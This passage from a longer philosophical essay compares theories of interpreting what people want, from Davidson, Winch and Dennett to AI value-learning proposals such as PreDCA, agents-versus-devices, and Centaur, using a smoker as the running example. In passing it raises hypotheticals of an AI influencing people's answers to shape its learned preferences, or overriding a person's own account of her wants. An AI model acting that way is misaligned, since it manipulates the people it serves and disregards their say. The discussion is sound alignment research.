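He expects some indeterminacy, because no reading satisfies all six principles perfectly and there are many ways to compromise. His example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief, and a smoker who wants to stop is probably another. But he refuses to believe that two really different readings could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he says, it would show only that we hadn't found all the principles yet. He rightly calls this a credo. The planner and reward theorem would give him little reason to abandon it, since the theorem's stranger readings fit a person's behaviour only by ignoring Charity.

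### Why Davidson starts from agreement

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives his interpreter much less to work with. She knows only which sentences a speaker holds true, and that depends on what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes, neither of which she knows. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, and they differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands.) He may have misjudged the boat, or he may use the word "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and nothing blocks his view, most people would decide that he uses the word differently, because then his beliefs about the boat are reasonable.

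An interpreter can use thousands of other words to work out what a friend means, but she has none to use with a complete stranger. She can't tell what he believes until she understands his words, and she can't understand his words without knowing a good deal about what he believes. Davidson argues that she can only start by assuming that he is mostly right, and matching his sentences with conditions that, in her own opinion, hold when he accepts them. She can find his mistakes only after the matching works, because until then no sentence of his has a meaning for her that could turn out to be false. Davidson writes that "charity is forced on us," and he means it as a condition of understanding anyone, not as a kindness.

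Davidson thinks she cannot avoid relying on her own opinions by comparing both outlooks with something neutral, such as raw experience. To say that sentences fit all possible experience is just to say that they are true, and we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translating it into one we know. We therefore could not recognise an outlook that was largely true but impossible to translate. So no interpreter could have grounds to judge that other people's beliefs or concepts are radically different from her own. She can find smaller differences, and the more she shares with people, the more clearly she can state them.

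In the village, the visitor has to count people as mostly right about rivers, children, food and who is married to whom. The sentence about healing then becomes a local puzzle, like the yawl. Either the villagers falsely believe that taking a pebble out of a man cures him, or their word means something other than "healing" that the rite does achieve, perhaps getting quarrelling relatives into one room. The children at the river and the calm about the fever favour a new translation. Davidson adds that no general principle or evidence can force a choice between a difference in belief and a difference in concepts. But his method counts against translating the word as "theatre", because that would make false every sentence in which the villagers distinguish the rite from their plays.

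Some philosophers reject the whole argument. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that attributing beliefs doesn't require charity at all. If it did, he says, sceptical worries about the external world and other minds could not even arise, which he finds absurd. Davidson elsewhere welcomed roughly this consequence, so the objection will mostly persuade people who already take scepticism seriously, though it does show how strong a claim it is that attributing beliefs requires charity.

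### Grandy's principle of humanity

Richard Grandy, in *Reference, Meaning and Belief* (1973), thought that an interpreter who looks for agreement will sometimes misunderstand the speaker. Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking the only martini at the party out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. To make Paul's remark true, the interpreter would have to take it as being about the man in the garden. But Paul obviously means the man in front of him, and is wrong.

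Under Grandy's principle of humanity, an interpreter should make the relations among a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings as similar to her own as possible. The interpreter credits Paul with the false belief because the glass would have fooled her too. The two principles are more similar than their names suggest, since Davidson allows for errors that have an explanation, and under Lewis's better version of Charity, the interpreter should attribute the errors we would have made ourselves. The principles lead to different interpretations when the person could only have reached a true belief by luck.

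The visitor following Grandy asks what she would think if she had grown up in the village. She would have seen perhaps fifty fevers end within a few days of the singing, as most fevers do anyway, and she might well believe that the singing helps. So she can keep "healing" as the translation and attribute an understandable mistake to the villagers, whereas Davidson's method leans towards translating their word differently. How well this works depends on how well she can imagine growing up there. She has some experience to draw on if she has lit a candle in church for her sick mother, but may have very little if she finds all such practices baffling.

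### Measuring other people against ourselves

Stich's account, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981), centres on this reliance on the interpreter's own case. He reaches it by criticising Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what a person will do by treating her as a rational agent. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from her beliefs and never gets a sum wrong, so someone who replaced the ordinary notion of belief with Dennett's could no longer say ordinary things about people who make mistakes. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich the wrong change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat Stich of two cents.

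Irrational desires cause the same problem. Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he really wants the bar at the checkout, so he buys it and eats it. Brown dislikes hot weather but spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a spider to add to his collection. He wants the spider, though nobody would say he ought to. *Objections to the Intentional Stance* also objects that Dennett's method has little besides location and biological needs to distinguish one person's attitudes from another's. Neither would lead an observer to guess that Brown wants a spider.

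Stich considers two defences Dennett might offer. The first is that evolution keeps creatures close to the ideal, but natural selection favours useful beliefs, which needn't be true. An animal that falls ill once and then shuns every similar food will have many false beliefs about poison but a good chance of surviving. The second defence allows imperfect versions of the ideal, with particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning. Stich likes this better, but he doubts that there is an ideal to start from. He asks whether Descartes ought to have believed his theory of vortices, and whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food.

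His own theory does not use the notion of "ought". To say that someone believes the bridge is safe is to say that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say sincerely, "The bridge is safe." The similarity depends partly on what she would infer. How similar the states must be depends on why we are talking about her. He calls this "Protagorean parochialism", after Protagoras, who said that man is the measure of all things. The theory explains why we can easily describe a botched sum but struggle to say what someone with very bizarre ideas believes. The philosopher António Zilhão similarly thinks empathy is a more realistic basis for interpretation than Davidson's picture of people as rational agents. He finds this role for empathy in W. V. Quine's work on translation.

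If the visitor believed that the man had been healed, she would infer that the fever was over and that he could go back to work. The villagers infer neither, so she should hesitate to say that they believe he has been healed. Saying that they believe they saw a play is no better, since people don't bring their sick children to the leading actress a week after seeing a play. The visitor who lights candles might find "healing" close enough, and on Stich's account she could be right to use the word while the first visitor was right to avoid it. Stich can accept this because, in his view, the villagers' states are real and cause what they do, while the fit between those states and an observer's words varies.

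Dennett answered in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981) that the two standards are hard to separate. We judge how people ought to think by reflecting on how we think, so someone who measures a stranger against herself is already using a standard of good reasoning. This is a fair point about where the ideal comes from, but it doesn't help much with the lemonade seller, whose mistake is easy to recognise because everyone has made it, not because anyone approves of it.

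### Dennett's real patterns

Stich also complained that Dennett turns beliefs into convenient fictions. Dennett had conceded that it would be upsetting to discover that some apparent people were puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Stich asked why this should be upsetting if being usefully predictable is all it takes to have beliefs, since the puppets would be as predictable as before.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replies to the general charge by explaining in what sense a belief is real. He prints several copies of a row of black squares, made by a program that scatters random errors among the dots. The squares are plain at 1 per cent noise and gone at 50 per cent. In between, the description "black squares, with these exceptions" is shorter than a list of every dot. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not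 anyone has noticed it. For Dennett, beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort in what people do, so they are no more fictional than the squares, and a mistake such as a wrong sum counts as noise in the pattern.

Two observers may see different patterns in the same dots, because one accepts a simple pattern with a lot of noise and the other a more complicated pattern with less. Dennett thinks that both patterns can be real, and that two ways of attributing beliefs to a person could make somewhat different predictions with no deeper fact to decide between them. So on his view, the visitor and the villagers could both be right. Interpreting the rite as healing predicts when it will take place and in whose house. Interpreting it as theatre may better predict the mask, the timing, and the long pause before the pebble appears.

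Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that Dennett's talk of "stances" makes him sound less of a realist than he is, and that interpretation is more disciplined than this suggests. His rule is that an observer should attribute a want only when it unites episodes that nothing simpler unites. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it meets a certain chemical, the chemical explains the behaviour and there is no need to attribute a want. If an animal gets food in many different ways, in situations that share only the availability of food, it makes sense to say that it wants food. The rule also helps to decide what an animal wants. If a monkey gives an alarm call and its companions climb a tree, it may have wanted them to believe there was a leopard, or merely to climb. To show that it wanted them to have the belief, an observer needs cases in which its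 behaviour would make them believe there was a leopard without making them climb.

The visitor could look for cases like that. For example, a herdsman alone in the hills with his sick brother might sing the same songs and produce a pebble. Every episode would then involve illness, but not every one would have an audience, which is evidence for "healing". If the villagers skip the rite for sick people who have no relatives, and hold it for healthy men when important guests arrive, that is evidence for "theatre". Either way, the visitor supplies the candidate readings, but the villagers' behaviour can rule one out.

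### Winch, Taylor and the participants' own words

Peter Winch would have objected to how the visitor counts cases. In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), he argues that counting two acts as the same kind of thing takes a rule for what is the same, and that in human conduct the relevant rules belong to the people acting. He criticises the sociologist Vilfredo Pareto for grouping Christian baptism with pagan purification by water or blood. A Christian would strenuously deny that these are the same, and Winch thinks an observer can't dismiss that denial, because the Christian's idea of baptism is part of what makes the act a baptism.

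Winch allows observers to use their own concepts, provided these depend on concepts the participants use. Most traders don't speak of "liquidity preference", but the economist's term depends on ideas they use every day, such as money, cost and risk. "Theatre" clearly fails this test, because the villagers have a concept of a play, know how to apply it, and don't apply it here.

Winch's essay *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964) discusses the Azande of central Africa, who consulted an oracle by giving poison to a chicken and seeing whether it died. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had described the practice carefully and concluded that the Azande were mistaken about reality. Winch replies that what counts as real, or as a mistake about what is real, depends partly on the practice in which the question comes up. Zande crop magic looks like bad farming only if we assume that it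 is meant to produce bigger crops. The Azande also farmed competently, and the magic may have been a way of facing the fact that a harvest can fail whatever anyone does. Winch compares it to prayer. The singing over the fever might have a similar purpose, in which case nobody would want the fee back.

The visitor doesn't have to forget her own ideas to do this. Winch says that understanding another way of life means extending one's own, and he thinks birth, sex and death give everyone a place to start. His view is less convincing when a practice fails by its participants' own account. If the villagers did say the fever would be gone by morning, respect for their concepts would be a reason to call the rite a failure.

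In *Understanding and Ethnocentricity* (1985), Charles Taylor agrees that an interpreter must master people's self-descriptions, because otherwise she doesn't know what she is trying to explain. But he rejects what he calls the incorrigibility thesis, on which an explanation must stay within those descriptions and can never show them to be wrong. People deceive themselves and sometimes describe what they do in flattering or confused terms, and an interpreter who could never say so would be unable to explain much of their behavior. Readers often attribute the incorrigibility thesis to Winch, though the economist's example suggests that he allowed explanations to go beyond people's self-descriptions.

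Taylor doesn't want the visitor to fall back on her own vocabulary either. He wants her to develop a "language of perspicuous contrast" that describes their way of life and hers as two possibilities, each with its own blind spots. Observers of magic have long argued over whether it is mistaken technology or a symbolic expression of feeling. Taylor answers that this choice comes from modern societies, which separate controlling things from being in tune with what they mean. Other people may do both in one act. In that case, "healing" in the hospital sense describes only part of what the woman in the mask does, and "theatre" describes the rest poorly.

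Once the visitor has put it like this, she can still say that the singing has no effect on fevers. She may also notice that when she is ill, she wants more from a doctor than a lower temperature. Taylor is less clear about who decides whether a contrast is fair. Like Davidson, he has no neutral standard to appeal to, and an interpreter with a strong theory could easily produce a contrast that favours it.

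### What an interpreter can give up

Four of these positions make the interpreter's standard unavoidable. For Lewis, having beliefs means conforming more or less to our shared theory of persons. Davidson thinks nobody can identify a stranger's beliefs without first assuming agreement, and for Grandy and Stich, attributing a belief involves comparing the believer with oneself. Dennett is in between, since he thinks the patterns exist whoever looks at them, but an observer picks one to suit her purposes. For Winch and Taylor, the interpreter's standard is only a starting point. Winch expects her to extend it until it can accommodate the participants' concepts, and Taylor expects both sides to be open to correction.

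The two camps disagree less about the ritual than this suggests. Davidson's argument shows that the visitor must find the villagers right in most matters, which they are whether the rite is healing, theatre or something she has no word for. She can accept everything he says and still let them correct her about the rite. Winch and Taylor need something like Davidson's starting point, because she can't learn the villagers' concepts until she has understood many of their ordinary remarks about rivers and children. When she speaks the language well enough, she can ask why nobody minded that the fever went on, and the answer may be something she wouldn't have guessed from the dictionary or her own good sense.

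## What happens if the AI reads people by its own explanatory standards?

Davidson's interpreter and Winch's anthropologist start from a human idea of good sense because they have no other. An AI could instead attribute a want to a person whenever doing so improves its explanation of the data, much as astronomers found Neptune by asking what would best explain the path of Uranus. Several researchers have proposed exact criteria of this kind. The criteria mention little or nothing peculiar to human beings, so in principle an AI could use them to find out what the smoker wants without sharing her idea of good sense or anybody else's.

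### When a goal shortens the message

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, proposed attributing a goal to a mind when a description of events that includes the goal and the mind's ability is shorter than one that leaves them out. If a coin lands in some random-looking order over 30 tosses, anyone can claim afterwards that a mind wanted exactly that order, but stating that goal takes as long as listing the tosses. When a chess champion plays an amateur, an observer can't foresee the champion's moves, but she can predict how the game will probably end from knowing that he wants to win and is very good at chess, which leaves less to describe.

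In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) has an observer measure a mind's ability by calculating the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high in the mind's preferences as the one it achieved. If that fraction is one in 1,024, the mind has exerted ten bits of optimisation, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

The test also requires that no description without a goal does as well. We can describe a coin that always lands heads without saying that it wants to. Under this test, then, whether something has wants depends on who is describing it. The smoker's sister can hardly explain the course fee without saying that the smoker wants to stop, or wants to look as if she does. But Yudkowsky noted that a sufficiently powerful mind might never need to describe humans in terms of wants, since it could follow the regularities in a brain the way a mechanic follows the parts of an engine.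 So by his test, an AI might have less reason to attribute wants to the smoker as it got better at predicting her.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between Dennett's stances into a calculation that compares describing a system as a device with describing it as an agent. A device follows a rule that goes straight from what has happened so far to what it does next. An agent has a goal and usually does what serves it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device. The neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the board, but describing it as a device takes an enormous list of arbitrary-looking numbers, so it is much shorter to say that it wants to win.

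The calculation has five steps.

1. List the possible devices and give each one a weight, for example by giving shorter programs more. Work out how probable each device makes the observed behaviour, and add up the weighted probabilities. Call the total M_d.
2. List the possible goals, and for each goal work out the best action at every step.
3. Assume that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. Since nobody knows ε, average over every value from 0 to 1. If there are two options at each step and one of them is best, an agent that took the best action k times in T steps gets the probability k!(T − k)!/(T + 1)!.
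4. Give each goal a weight and add up the weighted probabilities. Call the total M_g.
5. Start from even odds. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g/(M_d + M_g).

They tested this on a yellow triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could respond only to the cell in front of the triangle and the triangle's last move, and the only possible goals were the four balloons. The odds below follow from the likelihoods they report.

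| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |
| Made for one balloon, then turned to another (agents keep one goal) | Device | About a trillion to 1 |
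| The same path (agents may change goals) | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |

Most of these results match what a person would say. But the last two rows describe the same path, and the near-certain answer reverses because the observer allowed agents to change their minds. The results also depend on the list of goals. A triangle that follows the walls is classified as a device. Someone watching might say that it wants to avoid walls, but that goal wasn't on the list.

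The same formulas apply to the smoker. Suppose that on ten occasions someone offers her a cigarette or a piece of nicotine gum, and she takes the cigarette nine times. If every ε is equally likely, the probability of these choices is 9! × 1!/11!, or 1/110, for an agent that wants cigarettes and makes one mistake (k = 9). The probability is also 1/110 for an agent that wants gum and makes nine mistakes (k = 1), and for a device that takes the item on the left about nine times in ten when the cigarettes are on the left.

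Moving the cigarettes helps a little. If they are on the left five times and on the right five times, a device needs a separate rule for each arrangement, so its probability falls to 1/180 and the chance that she is an agent rises to 62 per cent. The two goals are still tied, and to break the tie the observer must again assume something about the planner, in this case that people usually get what they want. (This kind of tie is less likely on the grid, because the triangle has four possible moves and an agent that kept missing the best one would have to spread its errors over the other three.) The model of error is also crude, because it makes a slip equally likely on every occasion, whereas the smoker may lapse mainly after arguments.

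Counting only the length of programs creates a further difficulty. Any agent can be rewritten as a device by putting the planning procedure inside the program, which adds a fixed amount to its length, so the agent description can never be favored by more than a fixed factor. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for computing time. Since agents' planning would go unpenalized, almost everything might then look like an agent, so they propose a heavier penalty for complicated goals. These are sensible repairs, but how far the smoker counts as wanting anything now depends on what the observer penalizes. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the resulting probability as subjective.

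### Kosoy's search for the user

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, assumes in her PreDCA proposal (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The proposal is for an AI that hasn't been told who its user is. The AI has to identify the user from its model of the world, then infer what the user wants.

1. The AI keeps hypotheses about the physical world and about what every possible program would output. To decide whether a program is running somewhere, it asks whether the world would look different if that program had given a different output.
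2. Among the running programs, it looks for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. The woman who pressed the start button is one, and so is her cat, which could have chewed through the power cable.
3. For a precursor with policy π* and a possible utility function U (a score for how good an outcome is), it measures how hard it would be to do as well by luck: g = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(π*)], where π is a policy drawn at random.
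4. It gives each utility function a probability proportional to 2^(−K(U))/Pr[U(π) ≥ U(π*)], where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U. The likeliest utility functions are simple ones that the precursor serves unusually well.
5. It discards the cat and any other unsuitable precursors, using their level of intelligence, a rough model of human thinking and how directly their actions affect the AI.
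6. It acts to maximise the utility function of whoever is left, as that function stood before the AI existed. Changing what she wants afterwards would gain the AI nothing.

A random policy can make each of the smoker's ten choices by coin toss. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 11 contain at least nine cigarettes, so "she wants cigarettes" scores 1,024/11, or about 93. All but one of the sequences contain at least one piece of gum, so "she wants gum" scores almost exactly 1. If the two claims are equally simple, the odds in favour of cigarettes are about 93 to 1.

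A third candidate is that she wanted exactly what she did, including the one piece of gum. Only one sequence satisfies it, so it scores 1,024 before any penalty for its extra complexity. If the exception takes five extra bits to describe, the score falls to 32 and the gum counts as a slip. If it takes three, the score is 128 and the gum becomes part of what she wants. The smoker might say that the gum was the one time she did what she wanted. The formula would treat this statement, like her paying for the course, as one more thing she did. With enough such evidence, a utility function about her health might win, but her opinion about which acts were slips would never have any special authority under the formula.

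*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) adapts Kosoy's idea to an AI built from neural networks. One part learns a model of the world and is judged only on how well it predicts observations. A program called the Agentometer searches that model for the policy of the operator, the person the AI should serve. Another program, the Utiliscope, infers the operator's utility function by weighing simplicity against g, and a final part searches for actions that score well by that function. Under this proposal, a person's irrational acts should show up as a lower g, because a utility function that accounted for each one would be too complicated.

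The proposal also lists its own weak points. Simplicity and g probably shouldn't count equally, and the plan is to find the right balance by testing on simple agents. But the tests can only show whether the balance is right if someone already knows what the agents want. People might also be bad at pursuing what they would endorse and good at pursuing things they wouldn't, as in the smoker's scores of 93 and 1. According to the proposal, this pattern is less likely, though experiments may be needed to find out. In 2022 it was also unclear, even in principle, how to identify the programs running inside a neural network's model of the world.

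### What a formula can do that a friend can't

Despite these gaps, the formulas are more explicit than anything in Lewis or Taylor. Someone who disagrees with Lewis's interpreter about what Karl ought to want can only offer a different opinion. If they disagree with the score of 93, they can say which term is wrong, perhaps because they think coin tosses are a poor comparison or five bits is too much for one piece of gum.

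A formula also doesn't rely on the person to know or admit what she wants. An AI that learns from people's answers may have a reason to influence them, and PreDCA removes that reason by giving the AI no special channel through which people state their preferences. The smoker's own account might also be wrong. Suppose she sincerely believes that she wants to stop, but opens emails from the course only when her husband is in the room, and smokes more when he is away. A utility function that values being seen to try would explain both habits, and the AI could infer it despite her sincerity.

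Kosoy has a more ambitious reason for confidence. She thinks "agent" and "value" are natural concepts, because a fairly simple structure explains why complicated thinking machines work at all. If so, any good enough observer would arrive at the same concepts, so they wouldn't be peculiar to the AI, just as the concept of a planet isn't peculiar to astronomers. Armstrong, with his preference stance, holds nearly the opposite view.

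*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* grants that the right theory of preferences is supposed to remove the accidents of human behaviour, but doubts that it could. It argues that people's biases are so numerous and systematic that even a very capable method might mistake a civilisation's quirks for its values, and the AI would then build those quirks into the future. The critique also finds places where the mathematics limits which values can be represented. At the time, Kosoy's framework allowed an AI to assign only positive value to the running of a program, so the AI would always prefer that more programs run. The framework could not represent a person's wish for a simulation of pain to stop.

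### Below the level of wants

Steiner's objection to these methods begins with how the world-model is scored. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he argues that human values appear only within a narrow range of abstraction, above biology and below population statistics. A chemist who tracks the nicotine in the smoker's blood works below that range, and a health ministry that forecasts how many smokers will relapse this year works above it. Scoring a model on predictive accuracy doesn't keep it within the range. With enough data and computing power, more detail improves the predictions, so training for accuracy pushes the model towards less abstract descriptions.

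People could try to keep the model at the right level by talking to it. If it learns from text as well as observation, it should learn what they mean by "want", and they could then use the word in instructions. Steiner doesn't expect this to work in the limit, because once the model divides up the world differently from people, it will also extend their words to new cases differently. He allows that there may be some way to make it work in practice.

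A programmer might instead force the model to have separate parts labelled "beliefs" and "wants", and adjust both until the predictions are good. Steiner sees problems with this whether the model is strict or flexible. If it assumes perfect rationality, it has to conclude that people value lottery tickets and driving without a seat belt, and that survival can't matter much because humanity makes only half-hearted efforts to survive. If it allows for laziness and bias, it faces the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A sufficiently flexible model can even predict each act from the person's atoms, then record that she assigned a high utility to that act, so that whatever she does counts as what she wanted.

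Steiner worries that training an AI for accuracy does nothing to steer it away from this reading. He came to suspect that any model expressive enough to learn human values is also expressive enough to predict people without thinking about them as people do.

PreDCA penalises that reading for its length, but the penalty might not be enough. Suppose the smoker's choices are all between two options, she takes the cigarette 90 per cent of the time, and the AI compares her with a random policy that tosses a coin for each choice. "She wants cigarettes" then scores about 0.53 bits per choice, and "she wants whatever she does" scores a full bit. If a program that reproduces all her behaviour takes a billion bits, the second reading overtakes the first after about two billion choices, which she might make in a lifetime if every small movement counts as one. The problem goes away if the AI strongly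 favours simple policies when it draws random ones, because it would then draw her exact behaviour often enough to keep the reading's score from exceeding its penalty. So whether the AI can find a slip anywhere in her life depends on how it draws the random policies.

An AI with limited memory can't track every atom, and some of its shortcuts may look a lot like beliefs and wants. Steiner doesn't think limited memory would single out one psychology either. A large model could contain several overlapping descriptions of the smoker, perhaps as a person fighting a craving, as a collection of habits set off by particular places, and as a wife who keeps up appearances. Each would roughly match what people mean by a mind, and which of them remained would depend on how the programmers had trained the model. A commenter on *Finding Goals in the World Model* raised the related difficulty that the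 Agentometer would presumably stop detecting the operator if the AI replaced its picture of her as an agent with a better representation.

### Is this just a problem for better machine learning?

One reader of Steiner's 2019 post disagreed with it, and the two argued at length in the comments. The reader's values didn't seem to him cut off from biology or population statistics, since he wanted a healthy body and many people living happy lives. He would welcome an AI finding a good way to express such values in lower-level terms. He thought the real danger was that the AI would extend them badly to new situations. But he argued that generalising from examples to new cases is the central problem of machine learning, and that researchers would have to solve it anyway to build an AI powerful enough to worry about.

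He also suggested that the AI find all the generalisations that seemed reasonable, construct cases where they conflicted, and ask the person about those cases until few generalisations remained. A traveller learns the values of a foreign country in much the same way, though no two brains encode the world alike. The AI wouldn't have to generalise perfectly, as long as it could recognise when its models might not apply and ask.

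Steiner answered that an algorithm doesn't generalise well by itself. Dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training, helps with image recognition because it favours smooth boundaries between categories, and researchers already know that those boundaries are usually smooth. The training data don't determine how to generalise beyond them, so that information has to come from the model and the training procedure. For human values, somebody has to supply it, and that is hard work.

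Steiner also distinguished several things people mean by generalising well. A program may predict more answers of the kind it was trained on. It may go beyond them, as when a program that has learned to turn handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary has to convert 33. Or it may do better than its examples, as when a program learns a video game from mediocre players and ends up playing better than they do. An AI acting for people needs this last ability, and he said that progress in predicting more of the same wouldn't necessarily provide it. The reader thought that well-chosen questions could take a program from the second ability to the third.

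Steiner only partly accepted the reader's comparison to a traveller in a foreign country. He noted that people who agree about everyday cases can disagree widely about trolley problems or utopias, and that a traveller who does well has usually learned the local concepts by talking to people. He also distrusted the answers to well-chosen questions, because people say foolish things about remote situations, sometimes to protect their self-image. An AI is likely to be most uncertain about the cases on which people are least reliable, and it might treat their guesses as strong evidence. He concluded that the AI needs an explicit model of the person, with her preferences as objects in it, so that it can judge how far to trust each answer.

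The reader's method would settle a lot about what the smoker values. An AI could ask whether she would mind if the craving disappeared overnight, or whether she would still take the course if nobody knew about it, and her answers would count against some interpretations. But before asking her anything, the AI would have to decide which generalisations seem reasonable, and neither of them explained how to do that without a human idea of what is reasonable.

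### Centaur

Steiner and his reader were arguing about future systems. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues have since published a large test of prediction, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They took Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, which include more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, takes a description of the task and what a participant has done so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

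Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 on participants whose data it hadn't seen, where lower is better. The original Llama scored 0.58, and the models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks scored 0.56. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a participant made, compared with about 57 per cent for the psychologists' models, and it did better than those models in almost every experiment.

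Many of the psychologists' models describe what people value, using numbers for how much someone dislikes a loss or how quickly she learns which option gives the best reward. Nobody built such numbers into Centaur, so an AI can evidently predict people well without an explicit step that attributes wants to them. It is harder to tell whether Centaur attributes wants implicitly. Llama was trained on a vast amount of human writing, most of it by people who assume that people have wants, and it came close to the specialised models even without the extra training that produced Centaur.

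Critics doubt that Centaur reproduces human thinking. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory task, when most people manage about seven, and that it could produce reaction times of a millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to choose a particular option, and Centaur often still gave people's answers to the original task. Someone who read the instructions as what the experimenter wanted would be unlikely to do that. Centaur seems to rely partly on regularities in the answers and less on what anyone is trying to do.

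This supports Steiner's claim that a model can predict people without thinking about them as people do, but the experiments are an easy test. Unlike the smoker, participants are usually told what counts as success and often paid for it, so most of them want roughly the same thing and a model loses little accuracy by ignoring what they want.

### The mouse and the cheese

If prediction doesn't settle what someone wants, a better measure of goals may not either. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. It focuses on a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming someone is pursuing that goal predicts the behaviour well. In MacDermott's example, a mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese in a maze is probably after the cheese.

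Some of the difficulties are technical. In a maze without any cheese, wandering at random serves the goal of getting cheese as well as anything else does, so a hungry mouse looks no different from an idle one. Rajcic and Søgaard think researchers could easily repair this. They worry more about how specifically to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may or may not accept mozzarella. All of these goals predict the same path through the maze. To tell them apart, a researcher has to define each one precisely and then build a situation in which they predict different behavior.

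A second mouse makes things harder. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first expects the second to think. The amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The smoker is in a similar position when her husband is in the room, because what she does can depend on what she expects him to think.

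Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't remove the difficulty. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, since networks can pursue the same goal through very different mechanisms. Their result is weak evidence about brains, or even about large language models. The tasks only involved sorting points into two groups, and they admit that the detection program may have been at fault.

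They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the model someone has used to describe it. They think researchers can keep using such measures, but should state the assumptions behind them and keep to settings where those assumptions hold. Orseau and colleagues would have little reason to object, since they call their own definition of agency relative. The conclusion is more awkward for Kosoy, because his AI can't just report how well each utility function fits. It has to act on one of them or on some mixture.

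In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a therapist tells her client that the client has really been looking for recognition all along. The therapist may be right, and a formula that ignored the client's own account might reach the same conclusion sooner. But the client can reply that this is wrong, and a good therapist will treat that reply differently from the rest of the client's behaviour.

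## What would it be to read people as they want to be read?

A client who tells a therapist, "No, that isn't what I was looking for," is objecting to how the therapist understands him. Charlie Steiner thinks a value-learning AI should use objections like this to change how it models people. In his view, nobody has one set of true values, so the AI has to choose among several reasonable descriptions of a person, and it should choose by finding out how the person wants to be described.

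In 2019 Steiner mostly asked how an AI could come to see people as having wants at all. Two years later, Steiner's five-post sequence *Reducing Goodhart* turned to the choice between different ways of seeing those wants.

### Why wanting to go to the gym takes a gym

In *The AI is the model* (2019), Steiner uses the example of his own wish to go to the gym. The AI's predictive world-model, which he calls its native ontology, may represent the building as steel and rubber, or as some pattern that no human language has a word for. But Steiner wants to go to the gym as he thinks of it. It would still be that gym if it moved across the street, but perhaps not if a new owner replaced the weights with trampolines. Steiner calls abstraction "contagious" because an AI that describes him as wanting to go to the gym needs his concepts of "go" and "gym" as well as a concept of him.

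A programmer might try to avoid this by building the best possible predictive model, then adding a rule that one object in it, the human, has desires. Steiner applies this to the example of someone who wants to eat a strawberry. With the rule added, the model represents her as an agent, but it still represents the strawberry as a mass of cells and eating as a series of chemical reactions. An AI working from that description might pump strawberry pulp into her stomach through a tube. People who think about her desire think of the strawberry as something she can buy, pick up and bite.

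Steiner borrows two ideas to describe what the AI needs. The psychologist James J. Gibson used the word "affordance" for what a thing lets someone do. A door affords opening and locking to most people, and an experienced burglar may also see ways to get past it. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used "umwelt" for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb and of mammals, which it recognises by smell and warmth. Steiner wants the AI to model a person's whole umwelt in terms of what it affords her, and calls this model an artificial intentional stance, after Dennett. The smoker's umwelt probably contains cigarette breaks. To a chemist, a break is a dose of nicotine that a patch can replace, but to her it may also be ten minutes outdoors when nobody can ask her for anything, which a patch doesn't provide.

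The AI also has to distinguish the person from everything around them. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI and a human work as a team and only the human knows the goal, the programmer assumes that an agent of a certain kind produces the behaviour the AI sees. But the whole universe produces what reaches the AI's sensors. If the AI can model only part of the universe, that part won't necessarily be one person. The AI might cooperate with the smoker, her phone and the tobacco company's advertising department as if they were one agent with one set of goals.

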